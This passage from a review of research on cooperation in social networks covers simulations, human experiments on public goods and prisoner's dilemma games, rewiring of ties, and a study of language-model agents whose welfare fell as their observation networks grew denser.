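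Real people may also be more reluctant to resume cooperating than to continue. In another version of the model, agents who had just cooperated did so again only if at least 60 percent of their neighbours cooperated, while agents who had just defected required 90 percent. Clustering still protected cooperation, but the effect faded when Spencer added many generous agents, who cooperated even when few of their neighbours did. Adding stingy agents made cooperation fragile. In a network of 200 agents where a fifth were stingy and 30 percent defected at the start, cooperation survived only if clustering was above about 0.7.

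However, the separation that protects other groups can also keep a failed group from recovering. Once all six members of an isolated group have stopped cooperating, none of them has a cooperating neighbour to respond to, even if everyone else in the network still cooperates.

### Agents who only observe one another

An interaction network determines whose actions affect an agent's payoff, and an observation network determines whose behaviour the agent can see. Most models use the same ties for both. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) describes a physical layer for interactions and a separate information layer for learning.

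Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, changed only the observation network, in which a link let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. Ten identical language-model agents played a game in a single group for 20 rounds. By default, each agent knew its own history and received an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The agents could not send messages, and the links stayed the same from the second round on. In most of the 1,080 episodes, they varied either the number of links or their arrangement across six games.

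In three of the games, an action that is attractive to one agent can harm the group:

- In the public goods game, each agent contributes up to 20 tokens and gets back half a token for each one it puts in, while the group as a whole gets five.
- In the threshold version, contributions earn nothing until the group has put in 800 tokens over the course of the game. After that, the group receives 400 in every remaining round.
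- In the congestion game, agents choose between staying at home and going to a bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than seven of the ten go.

The other three were a stag hunt, a game of guessing numbers that add up to a hidden target, and a game in which exploring an unknown option can help everyone.

More observation tended to lower welfare in the first three games. In the public goods game, total welfare (counting later rounds slightly less) was highest with no links, at 9,299, and fell to 5,514 with all 90 possible links. The total would have been about 12,830 if everyone had contributed everything and about 2,566 if nobody had contributed anything, so the agents gave about 66 percent of their tokens without links and 29 percent with all of them. In the congestion game, welfare fell from 192 to 125.

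In the threshold game, welfare fell from 3,628 without links to 3,057 with about 40, recovered almost completely with 55 to 70, and then dropped to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spread free-riding but also helped agents coordinate to reach the threshold. More links raised welfare in the guessing and exploration games and made no clear difference in the stag hunt.

The records of individual decisions show that agents responded to what they saw. In the public goods game, a player gave about 0.38 tokens more in the next round when the agents it observed had given one token more on average, after controlling for its own last contribution and those of agents it could not see. This copying mainly spread low contributions in this population, although it could have spread high ones just as well.

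Ilami and Heydari arranged 40 links in four ways. In all three games where selfish behaviour could harm the group, two communities joined by a bridge had the lowest welfare, 13 to 33 percent below the best arrangement.

| Observation network | Spectral gap | Public goods | Threshold | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 0.34 | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Equal number of ties | 0.44 | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
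| Well mixed | 0.40 | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Two communities and a bridge | 0.07 | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |
| No links | – | 9,299 | 3,628 | 192 |

In the public goods game, agents gave about 35 percent of their tokens with the bridge design and 61 percent with hubs. All four designs led to lower average welfare in these games than having no links, so hiding what other agents did worked better than even the best design. The design made no significant difference in the two coordination games and changed welfare by less than 2 percent in the exploration game.

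The spectral gap measures how quickly behaviour evens out across a network. If each agent adopts the average behaviour of the agents it observes, the gap is the fraction by which the most persistent difference between agents shrinks each round. With the bridge, this is mainly the difference between the two communities. It takes nearly ten rounds (half the game) to halve at a gap of 0.07, but less than a round and a half at 0.40.

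Ilami and Heydari think that each community quickly settled on selfish behaviour because its members saw mostly one another. The bridge let in too little information from the other side to correct this. They call this explanation consistent with the evidence but not the only possible one, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- Every agent received the summary of the group's last result, whatever links it had. The bridge did not cut either community off from that information.
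- Evening out behaviour does not by itself raise welfare in the public goods game, which depends only on the total contributed. If agents have about the same number of ties, averaging hardly changes that total. Something else has to push contributions down, such as agents copying low contributions more readily than high ones.
- The network with equal numbers of ties had the largest spectral gap, but it did only slightly better than the bridge in the threshold and congestion games. In the threshold game, the difference was well within the margin of error.

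The finding that the bridge did badly is therefore strongest in the public goods game, and the reason remains uncertain. The experiment used only one small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and repeated each condition 12 times. With ten agents, modularity, clustering and the spectral gap all changed together. Ilami and Heydari also planted no selfish minority, so they measured how selfish behaviour developed among identical agents rather than whether a community could contain a few defectors.

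In *An experimental analysis of team production in networks*, Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2010) gave human participants the same team task on four networks whose links only carried information. The star was the most efficient of the three incomplete networks, and hubs were likewise the best of the four designs for the language-model agents. The participants behaved as conditional cooperators, responding to what they could see.

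### Why the findings differ

In models of network reciprocity, agents copy whoever earns most, but Ilami and Heydari point out that their agents did not. The shared pot also removed the advantage that cooperators gain by clustering. All ten agents received the same return from it, so a contributor who observed other contributors earned no more than one who observed free-riders. In the simulations of Lozano and colleagues and of Gianetto and Heydari, cooperators earned more when their own neighbours cooperated, and other agents could then copy them.

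Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperation in Networks Where the Learning Environment Differs from the Interaction Environment*, tested how cooperation changes when agents don't learn only from the neighbours they play with. Their agents sometimes compared payoffs with an agent from a separate learning network. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, cooperation fell as they did this more often. The drop was small when about 20 percent of the learning ties differed from the interaction ties, but severe when the two networks shared few ties. Making the interaction network scale-free helped cooperation much more than making the learning network scale-free.

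Separating the two networks does not always harm cooperation, and the 2007 paper that described them as layers reports that a difference between them can increase it. Inaba and Akiyama (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, also found that different ranges for interacting and copying helped in some cases.

Payoffs can't fully explain the different results, because Spencer's agents also ignored them and communities still protected cooperation. The studies also differ in where selfish behaviour started. Spencer began with full cooperation and a limited number of defectors, so some communities had few or none and could stay cooperative. In Ilami and Heydari's experiment, every agent had the same tendencies, and low contributions could develop inside both communities at once, so separating the communities couldn't keep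 them out.

Gianetto and Heydari's earlier simulations also began with uncooperative agents everywhere, but a cooperative community could earn more than its neighbours and spread its strategy. So separate communities seem to help if defection starts in only some of them, or if the payoffs from ties allow cooperation to spread back. Neither condition held in the experiment with language models.

The placement of defectors can decide the outcome even when the rule for cooperating stays the same. Suppose ten agents form two complete groups of five, with one tie between the groups. All cooperate at first, and ordinary agents keep cooperating while at least half their neighbours do. The table compares this network with a complete network of ten.

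| Fixed defectors | Cooperators left in two groups with a bridge | Cooperators left in the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in one group | 8 | 8 |
| 3 in one group | 5 | 7 |
| 5 in one group | 5 | 0 |
| 3 in one group and 2 in the other, away from the bridge | 0 | 0 |

Three defectors in one group stop its other two members cooperating, whereas all seven ordinary agents keep cooperating on the complete network, so separation makes the damage worse in this case. With five defectors in one group, separation keeps the other group cooperating, while the complete network loses all cooperation. If two of those five are instead in the second group, separation no longer protects it. The second group's agent at the bridge sees two defectors in its own group and one across the bridge, so it stops cooperating, and the last two cooperators then stop as well.

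## What happens when people play with selfish neighbours?

The agents in the last example stop cooperating as soon as too many of their neighbours defect. People are less predictable. The most direct test of how they respond to selfish neighbours is a set of 113 experiments that Suri and Watts ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Forty of these were checks, which showed that people's contributions online were similar to those in a laboratory, and that halving the pay per point made little difference. The other 73 experiments each had 24 players on a network.

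### The same decline on five networks

Each player played the six-person game with five neighbours for ten rounds. After each round, players saw their own total earnings and each neighbour's contribution, but not their neighbours' earnings. If conditional cooperators reinforce one another, contributions should decline least in the four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours are also connected to each other.

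In the 23 runs with only human players, contributions fell in much the same way on all five networks. Suri and Watts found no significant difference between the networks in any round. The smallest P-value was 0.17, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Contributions tended to stay high in runs where they began high, but the starting level could not depend on the network, because players saw only their own five neighbours.

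An earlier experiment seemed to show that network structure affects cooperation. In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007), groups of 18 people, with about four ties each, played a prisoner's dilemma for 80 rounds. Cooperation was significantly lower on the small-world network than on the ring or the random network. Suri and Watts object that the analysis added up cooperation over all 80 rounds, although a group that starts with high cooperation tends to stay that way. The gap between the networks was about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end, and the apparent effect of clustering disappeared after allowing for differences between sessions.

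Some of Suri and Watts's players took part in as many as 40 games, yet on average they gave about as much as less experienced players. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's Lausanne experiment suggests that contributions fall mainly because people learn that free-riding earns them more. If so, the experienced players should have given less. However, everyone had played at least one trial game, so some of this learning may already have happened.

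### Four planted players

Another 30 runs included the four computer players, which always gave nothing in 17 runs and always gave everything in the other 13. Suri and Watts did not tell the 20 human players that some neighbours might be computers. They placed the computer players so that every person had exactly one as a neighbour, except at a few positions on the random network. On all the networks, people gave less when the computer players gave nothing and more when the computer players gave everything.

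Suri and Watts show the size of the drop only in a graph, but they give figures for the rise. They compared the extra points the 20 people contributed with the extra points the planted cooperators gave beyond what players in the same four positions gave in the all-human runs.

| Network | Clustering | Extra points from the 20 people for each extra planted point |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 1.00 | 1.04 |
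| Groups joined in pairs | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Ring of loosely joined groups | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| Small-world | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Random regular | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Each planted player had five neighbours, so a ratio of about 1 means each neighbour gave roughly 0.2 points more for every extra point from the planted player. If an ordinary player would have given 5 points, a planted cooperator gives 5 more, and each of its five neighbours gives about 1 more in response.

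Suri and Watts report that people were as likely to reduce their contributions in response to low-contributing neighbours as to raise them in response to high-contributing ones. If the two responses were also equal in size, a planted free-rider would withhold 5 points and cause its neighbours to withhold about 5 more between them. The total loss would be about twice what the free-rider withheld, which is far from a collapse in contributions.

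Nine of the 17 runs with planted free-riders used the ring of loosely joined groups, where two unusually generous all-human runs made the results harder to interpret. The other four networks had two runs each, too few to show that free-riders do equal damage on every network.

### Why clustering made no difference

Suri and Watts's explanation is that clustering makes people's contributions more alike, whether that means giving less or giving more. Connected people gave more similar amounts than unconnected people, and two neighbours of the same planted player were more alike if they were also connected to each other. If one of them gives less because of a free-rider, the other sees this and has a second reason to give less. The same tie would reinforce generosity if the planted player were a cooperator. Where both kinds of influence are present, the two effects can cancel out.

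This cannot be the whole explanation. When all the planted players were cooperators, the reinforcement should all have been upwards, so the rise should have been largest in the separate groups. But it was about the same there as on the random network, which had fewer than a tenth as many triangles.

A simpler possibility is that people respond roughly in proportion to their neighbours' average contribution. Suppose everyone follows the average line from the Zurich experiment and has five neighbours. Each person's contribution then counts towards five other people's averages, so the average contribution in the next round depends only on the average in this round, however the ties are arranged. Clustering can change the average contribution only if people respond disproportionately, as Spencer's agents do at their threshold.

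### How far does the influence travel?

The 30 runs with spread-out planted players could not show whether influence reaches people two steps away, because nearly everyone had a planted player next to them. Suri and Watts therefore ran 20 more experiments on the four connected or partly connected networks, leaving out the separate groups. They placed four planted cooperators in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others had none but were two steps away.

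People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in the all-human runs. People with two planted cooperators as neighbours gave more than those with none but less than those with one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free-ride. That would fit the 12 percent of Zurich students who gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point.

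These experiments planted only cooperators, so they did not test whether defection reaches people two steps away. Defection may spread more easily than cooperation. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) analysed groups of about 20 people in which a cooperator paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. On fixed networks, both behaviours spread to direct neighbours, but defection seemed to spread more strongly. A cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about ten times as high when all their neighbours defected as when all of them cooperated. A defector's odds of switching to cooperation were only a little over twice as high when all their neighbours cooperated as when none did.

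Jordan and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments on fixed networks in which defection spread but cooperation did not. In those experiments, people could see their neighbours' earnings. Seeing that defectors earned more may have stopped them from following cooperative neighbours, though the experiments also used different payoffs.

Even for cooperation, Suri and Watts's test could easily have missed a small effect. If people give about 0.2 points more for each extra point a neighbour gives, a planted cooperator who raises its neighbour's contribution by 1 point will raise the next person's by only about 0.2 points on a scale of 10. That would be hard to detect with four to six runs on each network and large differences between runs.

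Fowler and Christakis (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, claimed that influence extends over three steps. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people played public goods games in groups of four. The groups changed after each of the six rounds, and no two people played together twice. When one member gave one unit more, each of the others gave about 0.19 units more to a new group in the next round. Members of that group then gave 0.07 units more in the following round, although they had never played with the first person.

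At the third step, the estimated effect was 0.03 and not statistically significant in the ordinary game, but 0.06 and significant in a version where players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Fowler and Christakis calculated that each extra unit a player gave in the first round led others to give about three more units in total during the rest of the game. They found no difference in strength between the influence of low and high contributions, so by the same calculation, each unit a selfish player withheld would lead others to give about three fewer.

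A chain of responses could plausibly explain the two-step result. If each step passes on 0.19 of a change, 0.036 is left after two steps, which is within the margin of error around 0.07. The three-step result is harder to explain this way. In the version with punishment, each step passes on 0.18, which leaves only about 0.006 after three steps, a tenth of the estimate. Several routes between the same two people could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

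Suri and Watts point out that a step in this analysis is also a step in time, because people carry their behaviour from one group to the next, so it differs from a tie in a fixed network. The two studies can therefore both be right. Someone who has just met a free-rider may give less to a new group, while on a fixed network the same reaction may be too weak to affect anyone beyond the free-rider's own neighbours.

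The type of game may matter too. In a coordination game, a player loses by failing to match a neighbour, so when one player changes, the next has a clear reason to change as well. Suri and Watts argue that social dilemmas need not have this effect, since nobody has to respond to a neighbour's free-riding. In Cassar's experiment, players of a coordination game did choose the option that was best for everyone significantly more often on the small-world network.

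### A lattice and a network with hubs

Suri and Watts gave everyone the same number of ties, so they could not test whether hubs protect cooperation. For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 on a square lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Each student had to make the same choice towards all neighbours. A student earned 7 for mutual cooperation with a neighbour, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise.

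On both networks, cooperation began at around 60 percent, dropped quickly to about 40 percent and then declined slowly to about 30 percent over 51 rounds. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. Their paper, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, gives the students' average cooperation rates as 37 percent on the lattice and 41 percent on the other network.

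The same students then played 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time, and cooperated 29 and 32 percent of the time. This was about eight percentage points less than with fixed neighbours. The order of play could account for the whole difference, because everyone played with fixed neighbours first, and cooperation had already fallen to about 30 percent before the neighbours began to change.

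Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. For students who had just defected, cooperative neighbours made no clear difference, or even made cooperation slightly less likely. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. Students could see their neighbours' earnings, but the gap between what cooperators and defectors earned did not predict the students' next choice. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) presents a model in which a mixture of moody conditional cooperators, constant cooperators and constant defectors cooperates as much on a network as in a well-mixed population.

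The experiment did not fully test the hub effect. In Santos and Pacheco's simulations, agents copy hubs because hubs have high total earnings. The students saw only earnings adjusted for the number of ties, so that they could not guess how many neighbours someone had. This resembles the models with averaged payoffs, in which hubs have little or no advantage. Cooperation did not clearly depend on a student's number of ties, but so few students were hubs that the estimates for them are imprecise.

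### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, thought that earlier experiments had failed because the benefit of cooperation was too small relative to its cost. Under the b/c rule, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours. In their first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds on small rings, with two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Cooperation remained high and stable when neighbours stayed the same, but declined when players changed positions every round.

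They then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games averaging 24 players each. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60. Players had two, four or six neighbours, which made nine combinations. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three combinations where the ratio of benefit to cost was larger than the number of neighbours. It continued to fall in the other six. By the last round, cooperation was significantly higher where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours than where the two were equal.

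Cooperators also formed clusters, as they do in models of network reciprocity. When the ratio was high enough, cooperators had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. When players changed positions every round, cooperation declined even at these ratios.

Rand and colleagues found more cooperation in the last round when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, even after controlling for the ratio itself, so a high ratio alone did not explain the result. Controlling for it raised the P-value from 0.002 to 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

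### Why the experiments disagree

Rand and colleagues checked earlier experiments against the b/c rule. The prisoner's dilemma in Aragón has no simple benefit and cost, so they used a generalised ratio, which for those payoffs is (10 + 7)/(10 − 7), or 5.67. They put Suri and Watts's ratio at 2.67. Counting the benefit to all five neighbours gives 0.4 × 5/0.6, or 3.33, so both estimates for Suri and Watts are below the number of neighbours.

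| Experiment | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Neighbours | Does the rule favour cooperation? | Cooperation with fixed ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 3.33 | 5 | No | Declined |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 on average | No | Not stable |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal ties | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes | Declined |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 6 | 2 | Yes | Stable |
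| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4, below the ratio | Yes | Levelled off |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6, at or above the ratio | No | Declined |

Payoffs can therefore explain why fixed ties failed to sustain cooperation for Suri and Watts and for Cassar, but not why they failed in Aragón. Rand and colleagues suggest that the school students there may have experimented more with their choices. A cooperator who switches to defection for no apparent reason can break up a cluster of cooperators. In the online games, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still defected 5.1 percent of the time when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and 14.1 percent of the time when it did not. Switching at a rate of 5.1 percent raises the ratio needed with four neighbours from 4 to 4.99, so more frequent switching could raise it above Aragón's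 actual ratio of 5.67. But people may also switch less often because cooperation is paying well, so the low rate may be partly a result of stable cooperation.

A deeper problem is that the rule assumes people copy high earners. Suri and Watts's players could not see their neighbours' earnings, and the students in Aragón apparently ignored them. Rand and colleagues did show people their neighbours' earnings, but the rule's success does not prove that anyone copied the richest neighbour. They suggest that people may instead cooperate as long as it does not leave them worse off than if everyone defected. With four neighbours, cooperating costs 40 points. If each cooperating neighbour gives 60, one is enough to cover the cost, but if each gives 20, it takes two. One cooperating neighbour is enough whenever the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours.

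On this account, a person can tolerate several selfish neighbours if cooperation is valuable enough. This would also help explain why clusters of cooperators break up when the benefit of cooperating is too small. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people played a prisoner's dilemma on grids where they could move to nearby empty places. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating neighbours who cheated them.

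Repeated play could also have led people who were thinking ahead to cooperate more when the ratio was high and they had few neighbours. When two selfish players meet repeatedly in a donation game, and each would respond to a defection by defecting forever, cooperating is in their interest if the chance of another round is at least *c/b*. That is one half at a ratio of 2 and one sixth at a ratio of 6. Having more neighbours makes retaliation less precise, because a player who defects against one free-rider must defect against everyone else too. Changing everyone's neighbours each round removes both the clusters and the chance to retaliate, so it cannot separate these explanations. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in many earlier experiments with fixed partners. That shows repetition is not enough at low ratios, but repetition could still matter at high ones.

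The experiments also differed in length and in whether players knew when the game would end. Suri and Watts told players that there would be ten rounds, which gives selfish players a reason to stop contributing near the end. Rand and colleagues' online players did not know that their games would last 15 rounds. But an unknown end is not enough to sustain cooperation, because the students in Aragón did not know when their game would end either.

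An experiment can have many participants but few independent groups, because people in the same network influence one another. The 1,229 students in Aragón therefore provide only one independent observation of each network. Suri and Watts had three to eight all-human runs per network, which makes a very large effect of structure unlikely, but not a modest one. Rand and colleagues had four online sessions for each combination, or 12 in which the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and 24 in which it did not. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed an experiment with more groups, in which 400 people played in 15 groups on fixed lattices and 10 groups whose neighbours changed. These people also cooperated much less than the models predict.

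## Does the freedom to cut ties protect a group?

In most of the models and experiments so far, agents could respond to a selfish neighbour only by changing their own behaviour, but people can often cut the tie instead. Doing so takes away part of the free-rider's income without harming anyone else. It protects the group only if the free-rider can't easily find new partners to exploit.

### Leaving compared with retaliating

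Suppose a cooperator loses 50 points per neighbour and gives each neighbour 100, and every agent must treat all its neighbours alike. One cooperator has five neighbours, of whom four cooperate and one free-rides. It has three options in the next round.

| Response | The cooperator earns | The free-rider loses | The other four lose in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop cooperating | 400 | 100 | 400 |
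| Cut the tie | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Retaliation earns the most at first, but as in the six-person game, it mostly harms the neighbours who cooperated. Cutting the tie takes the same 100 points from the free-rider and saves the cooperator 50.

A free-rider can end up earning less than a cooperator if enough of its neighbours cut ties. With five cooperating neighbours, a free-rider earns 500, twice what a cooperator would earn in its place. After three of them leave, it earns 200, less than the 250 of a cooperator who has kept all five. A selfish agent that expects this has a reason to cooperate. An agent that always defects will not change its behaviour, but it will have fewer neighbours to exploit.

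### How fast must ties change?

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 agents, with an average of 30 ties each, playing a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. If the ties were fixed, the b/c rule would require a ratio above 30.

Each step of the simulation updates either a strategy or a tie, and *W* is the number of tie updates per strategy update. In a strategy update, an agent may copy a random neighbour, as in Cardillo and Masuda's model. In a tie update, an agent with a defecting neighbour tries to replace the defector with one of the defector's neighbours. These are sensible candidates because defectors also seek out cooperators.

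When a cooperator wants to cut its tie to a defector, the defector wants to keep it, and the one with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way. Suppose each has 30 ties, half of them to cooperators. If mutual cooperation is worth 1, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 30. Payoffs have little influence at the researchers' usual setting (β = 0.005), so the cooperator still cuts the tie 46 percent of the time.

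When ties never changed, defectors won, as they would in a well-mixed population. When *W* was above about 4, cooperators eliminated the defectors. This critical value rose with the number of ties, because each agent had more bad ties to replace. Near the critical value, the few surviving cooperators became hubs because dissatisfied agents kept redirecting ties to them.

Santos and colleagues also found that ties had to change faster when payoffs had more influence on agents' decisions. Their result assumes that cooperators and defectors replace ties equally quickly. *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) dropped that assumption and found an arms race between cooperators and defectors to adjust their ties faster.

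The basic result also holds under a different rule for changing ties. In Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi's *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (2008), each agent's trust in a neighbour changes with what the agent earns from that neighbour, and agents tend to drop ties when their average trust is low. Cooperators again gathered in dense, stable clusters.

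### Fast and slow change among people

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested the idea in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, using the payoffs in the example above. Jordan and colleagues, whose results on fixed networks came from the same experiment, describe the procedure. Each group began with about a fifth of all possible ties. After each round, a computer picked some pairs at random. One member of each pair learned what the other had done in that round, and could then cut their tie, or form one if they had none.

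The computer picked 30 percent of pairs in the fast condition and 10 percent in the slow one. Cooperation held up in the fast condition, where people tended to leave defectors and connect to cooperators. It declined in the slow condition, as it did on fixed networks and on networks that the experimenters reshuffled every round.

Even the fast condition gave people limited control over their ties. Only one member of a pair could decide, so a cooperator had a 15 percent chance per round of being able to cut a particular tie. Over five rounds, the average length of a game, the chance of getting at least one opportunity was 56 percent, compared with 23 percent in the slow condition.

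This may be why defection kept spreading from neighbour to neighbour even when ties changed quickly. In the fast condition, a cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about 13 times as high when all their neighbours had defected as when all had cooperated. Jordan and colleagues had expected cooperators to keep cooperating and wait for a chance to cut ties. They suggest that people preferred to retaliate at once.

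In the first four rounds of the fast condition, defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps to attract new partners. From the fifth round, when people formed fewer new ties, defectors with cooperative neighbours were clearly more likely to start cooperating than other defectors. People who had just gained many new neighbours were also less influenced by their neighbours' behaviour.

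The early rounds alone are weak evidence that cooperation did not spread, because the estimated effect was slightly larger than the significant effect on fixed networks but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The increase over time is better evidence (P = 0.025).

### Can ties change too quickly?

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tried nine rewiring rates, from 0 to 100 percent of pairs per round. They recruited 1,529 people for 90 sessions, ten at each rate, averaging 17 people each. The payoffs and the initial share of ties were the same as in the 2011 experiment, but every game lasted 15 rounds, and the players did not know the number in advance.

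About 65 percent of people cooperated at the start. Cooperation held up best when the computer picked 70 percent of pairs, and fell visibly at 0, 30 and 100 percent. This partly conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which 30 percent was enough. The longer games may have given cooperation more time to decline. Shirado and colleagues consider the existence of a peak more important than its exact position.

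At low rates, people were eager for ties and often accepted defectors as neighbours. As they gained ties, they became choosier. But in every condition where ties could change, the network filled until 60 to 70 percent of possible ties existed. In a group of 17, that means about ten neighbours each instead of three.

Having neighbours who defected made people much more likely to defect. The researchers estimated that a cooperator with ten neighbours, five of them defectors, had a 40 percent chance of defecting in the next round. Cutting ties to three of those defectors would reduce this to 19 percent. Winning defectors back was harder, since a defector had a 50 percent chance of switching to cooperation only when 86 percent of its neighbours cooperated.

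Shirado and colleagues found that the rate at which people could change ties had to be between 70 and 90 percent for cooperators to cut ties to defectors faster than new ones formed. At higher rates, defectors could form new ties to cooperators as fast as cooperators cut them. The team thinks that at 100 percent, some conditional cooperators started defecting because they could not get rid of defectors. Other people defected throughout and seemed unaffected by losing ties, much like fixed defectors.

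But speed alone cannot explain the peak, which must also depend on when people become choosy and when they change their own behaviour. Suppose that cooperators always cut or refused ties to defectors, while defectors always kept or sought ties to cooperators. Each member of a pair decides equally often, so at any rate above zero, half of the pairs of a cooperator and a defector would have a tie in the long run, and a higher rate would only get them there sooner.

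Whether the freedom to cut ties protects a group may also depend on whether defectors can form ties without permission. Shirado and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which both people had to agree to a new tie, and cooperation rose steadily with the rewiring rate. That experiment had only 108 participants, who could play repeatedly, so experience may also have affected the result. Still, cooperators who can refuse a tie with a defector do not have to wait for a chance to cut it.

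People may not need to know much about possible partners for changing ties to help them cooperate. In an experiment by David Melamed and colleagues, changing ties produced very high cooperation even when people had no information about reputations (summary reproduced in Bownds, 2018). Cooperation was equally high in some fixed networks, so it does not always depend on changing ties.

Being able to move away is less useful than being able to cut ties. In the grid experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. A likely reason is that someone who moves to escape a defector may also leave good neighbours behind, whereas cutting a tie removes only the defector.

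### Software that changed people's ties

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis placed simple bots in groups of 16 people playing a 30-round game. Cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. Without the bots' help, only 5 percent of pairs could change their tie in each round.

In the main experiment, each person started with a tie to one of 16 bots. Some bots offered their human neighbour an extra, optional chance to make or cut a tie with another person. These offers raised the share of ties that could change each round from 5 to 16 percent. The bots chose whom to suggest in three ways, and each condition had eight groups.

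| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A chance to make or cut a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A chance to form a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Offering defectors introductions to cooperators was meant to encourage the defectors to cooperate, but it gave them more people to exploit. Offering to cut ties with defectors had the opposite effect. It reduced the number of ties at first, but people later formed new ones and ended with about as many as in the groups without bots. This was also the only condition in which cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors.

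The groups in that condition happened to start with the lowest cooperation, so part of the 19-point rise may be a return to a normal level. Measured from the average starting level across six conditions, 68.2 percent, the rise would be about 11 points. Even so, these groups finished 43 points above those without bots. The bots' cooperation does not explain this, because bots that cooperated without offering to change ties did not stop cooperation from declining. The effect also remained when people knew which neighbours were bots.

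Shirado and Christakis then tested a single bot with five ties in each of eight new groups. The bot cut ties with neighbours who had defected and connected to cooperators instead. If a cooperating neighbour had a tie to a defector, the bot offered that person a chance to cut it. The bot offered to introduce the person to another cooperator only if all of that person's neighbours cooperated.

This bot also raised cooperation, although it eventually spent more than half its time making introductions. Similar introductions had lowered cooperation when bots offered them to everyone from the start. Introductions therefore seem to help after cooperators have separated from defectors, but to do harm before then.

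### How prosperity can lead to collapse

If people seek ties with cooperators, a successful group will tend to gain ties, and a defector who joins it then has more people to exploit. In *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011) found that this can produce repeated cycles of growth and collapse.

The model is a network of 100 agents. At each step, one random agent disappears and a newcomer chooses a role model, usually one with a high payoff. The newcomer copies the role model's strategy, apart from rare mutations. It also forms a tie with the role model with probability *p* and with each of the role model's neighbours with probability *q*.

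In a typical run, *p* was 0.6, *q* was 0.85 and the benefit-to-cost ratio was 3. Newcomers copied prosperous cooperators and their many ties, so the network became dense. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, a cooperator with *k* cooperating neighbours earns 2*k* and a defector in the same position earns 3*k*, so the defector's advantage grows with every tie. In this run, the defector is about 4 percent more likely than the cooperator to become a role model if each has four ties, and about 82 percent more likely if each has 60.

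Defectors spread quickly and earnings fell. Once nearly everyone defected, well-connected agents no longer attracted more newcomers than others did, and the network broke into fragments. Cooperation could then restart from a pair of cooperators in one fragment. As they prospered and attracted newcomers, the network grew again.

A less connected network was safer, but its agents had few partners and earned little. With *q* at 0.6, cooperators lived in separate small groups, and switches between cooperation and defection were about a hundred times rarer than at 0.75.

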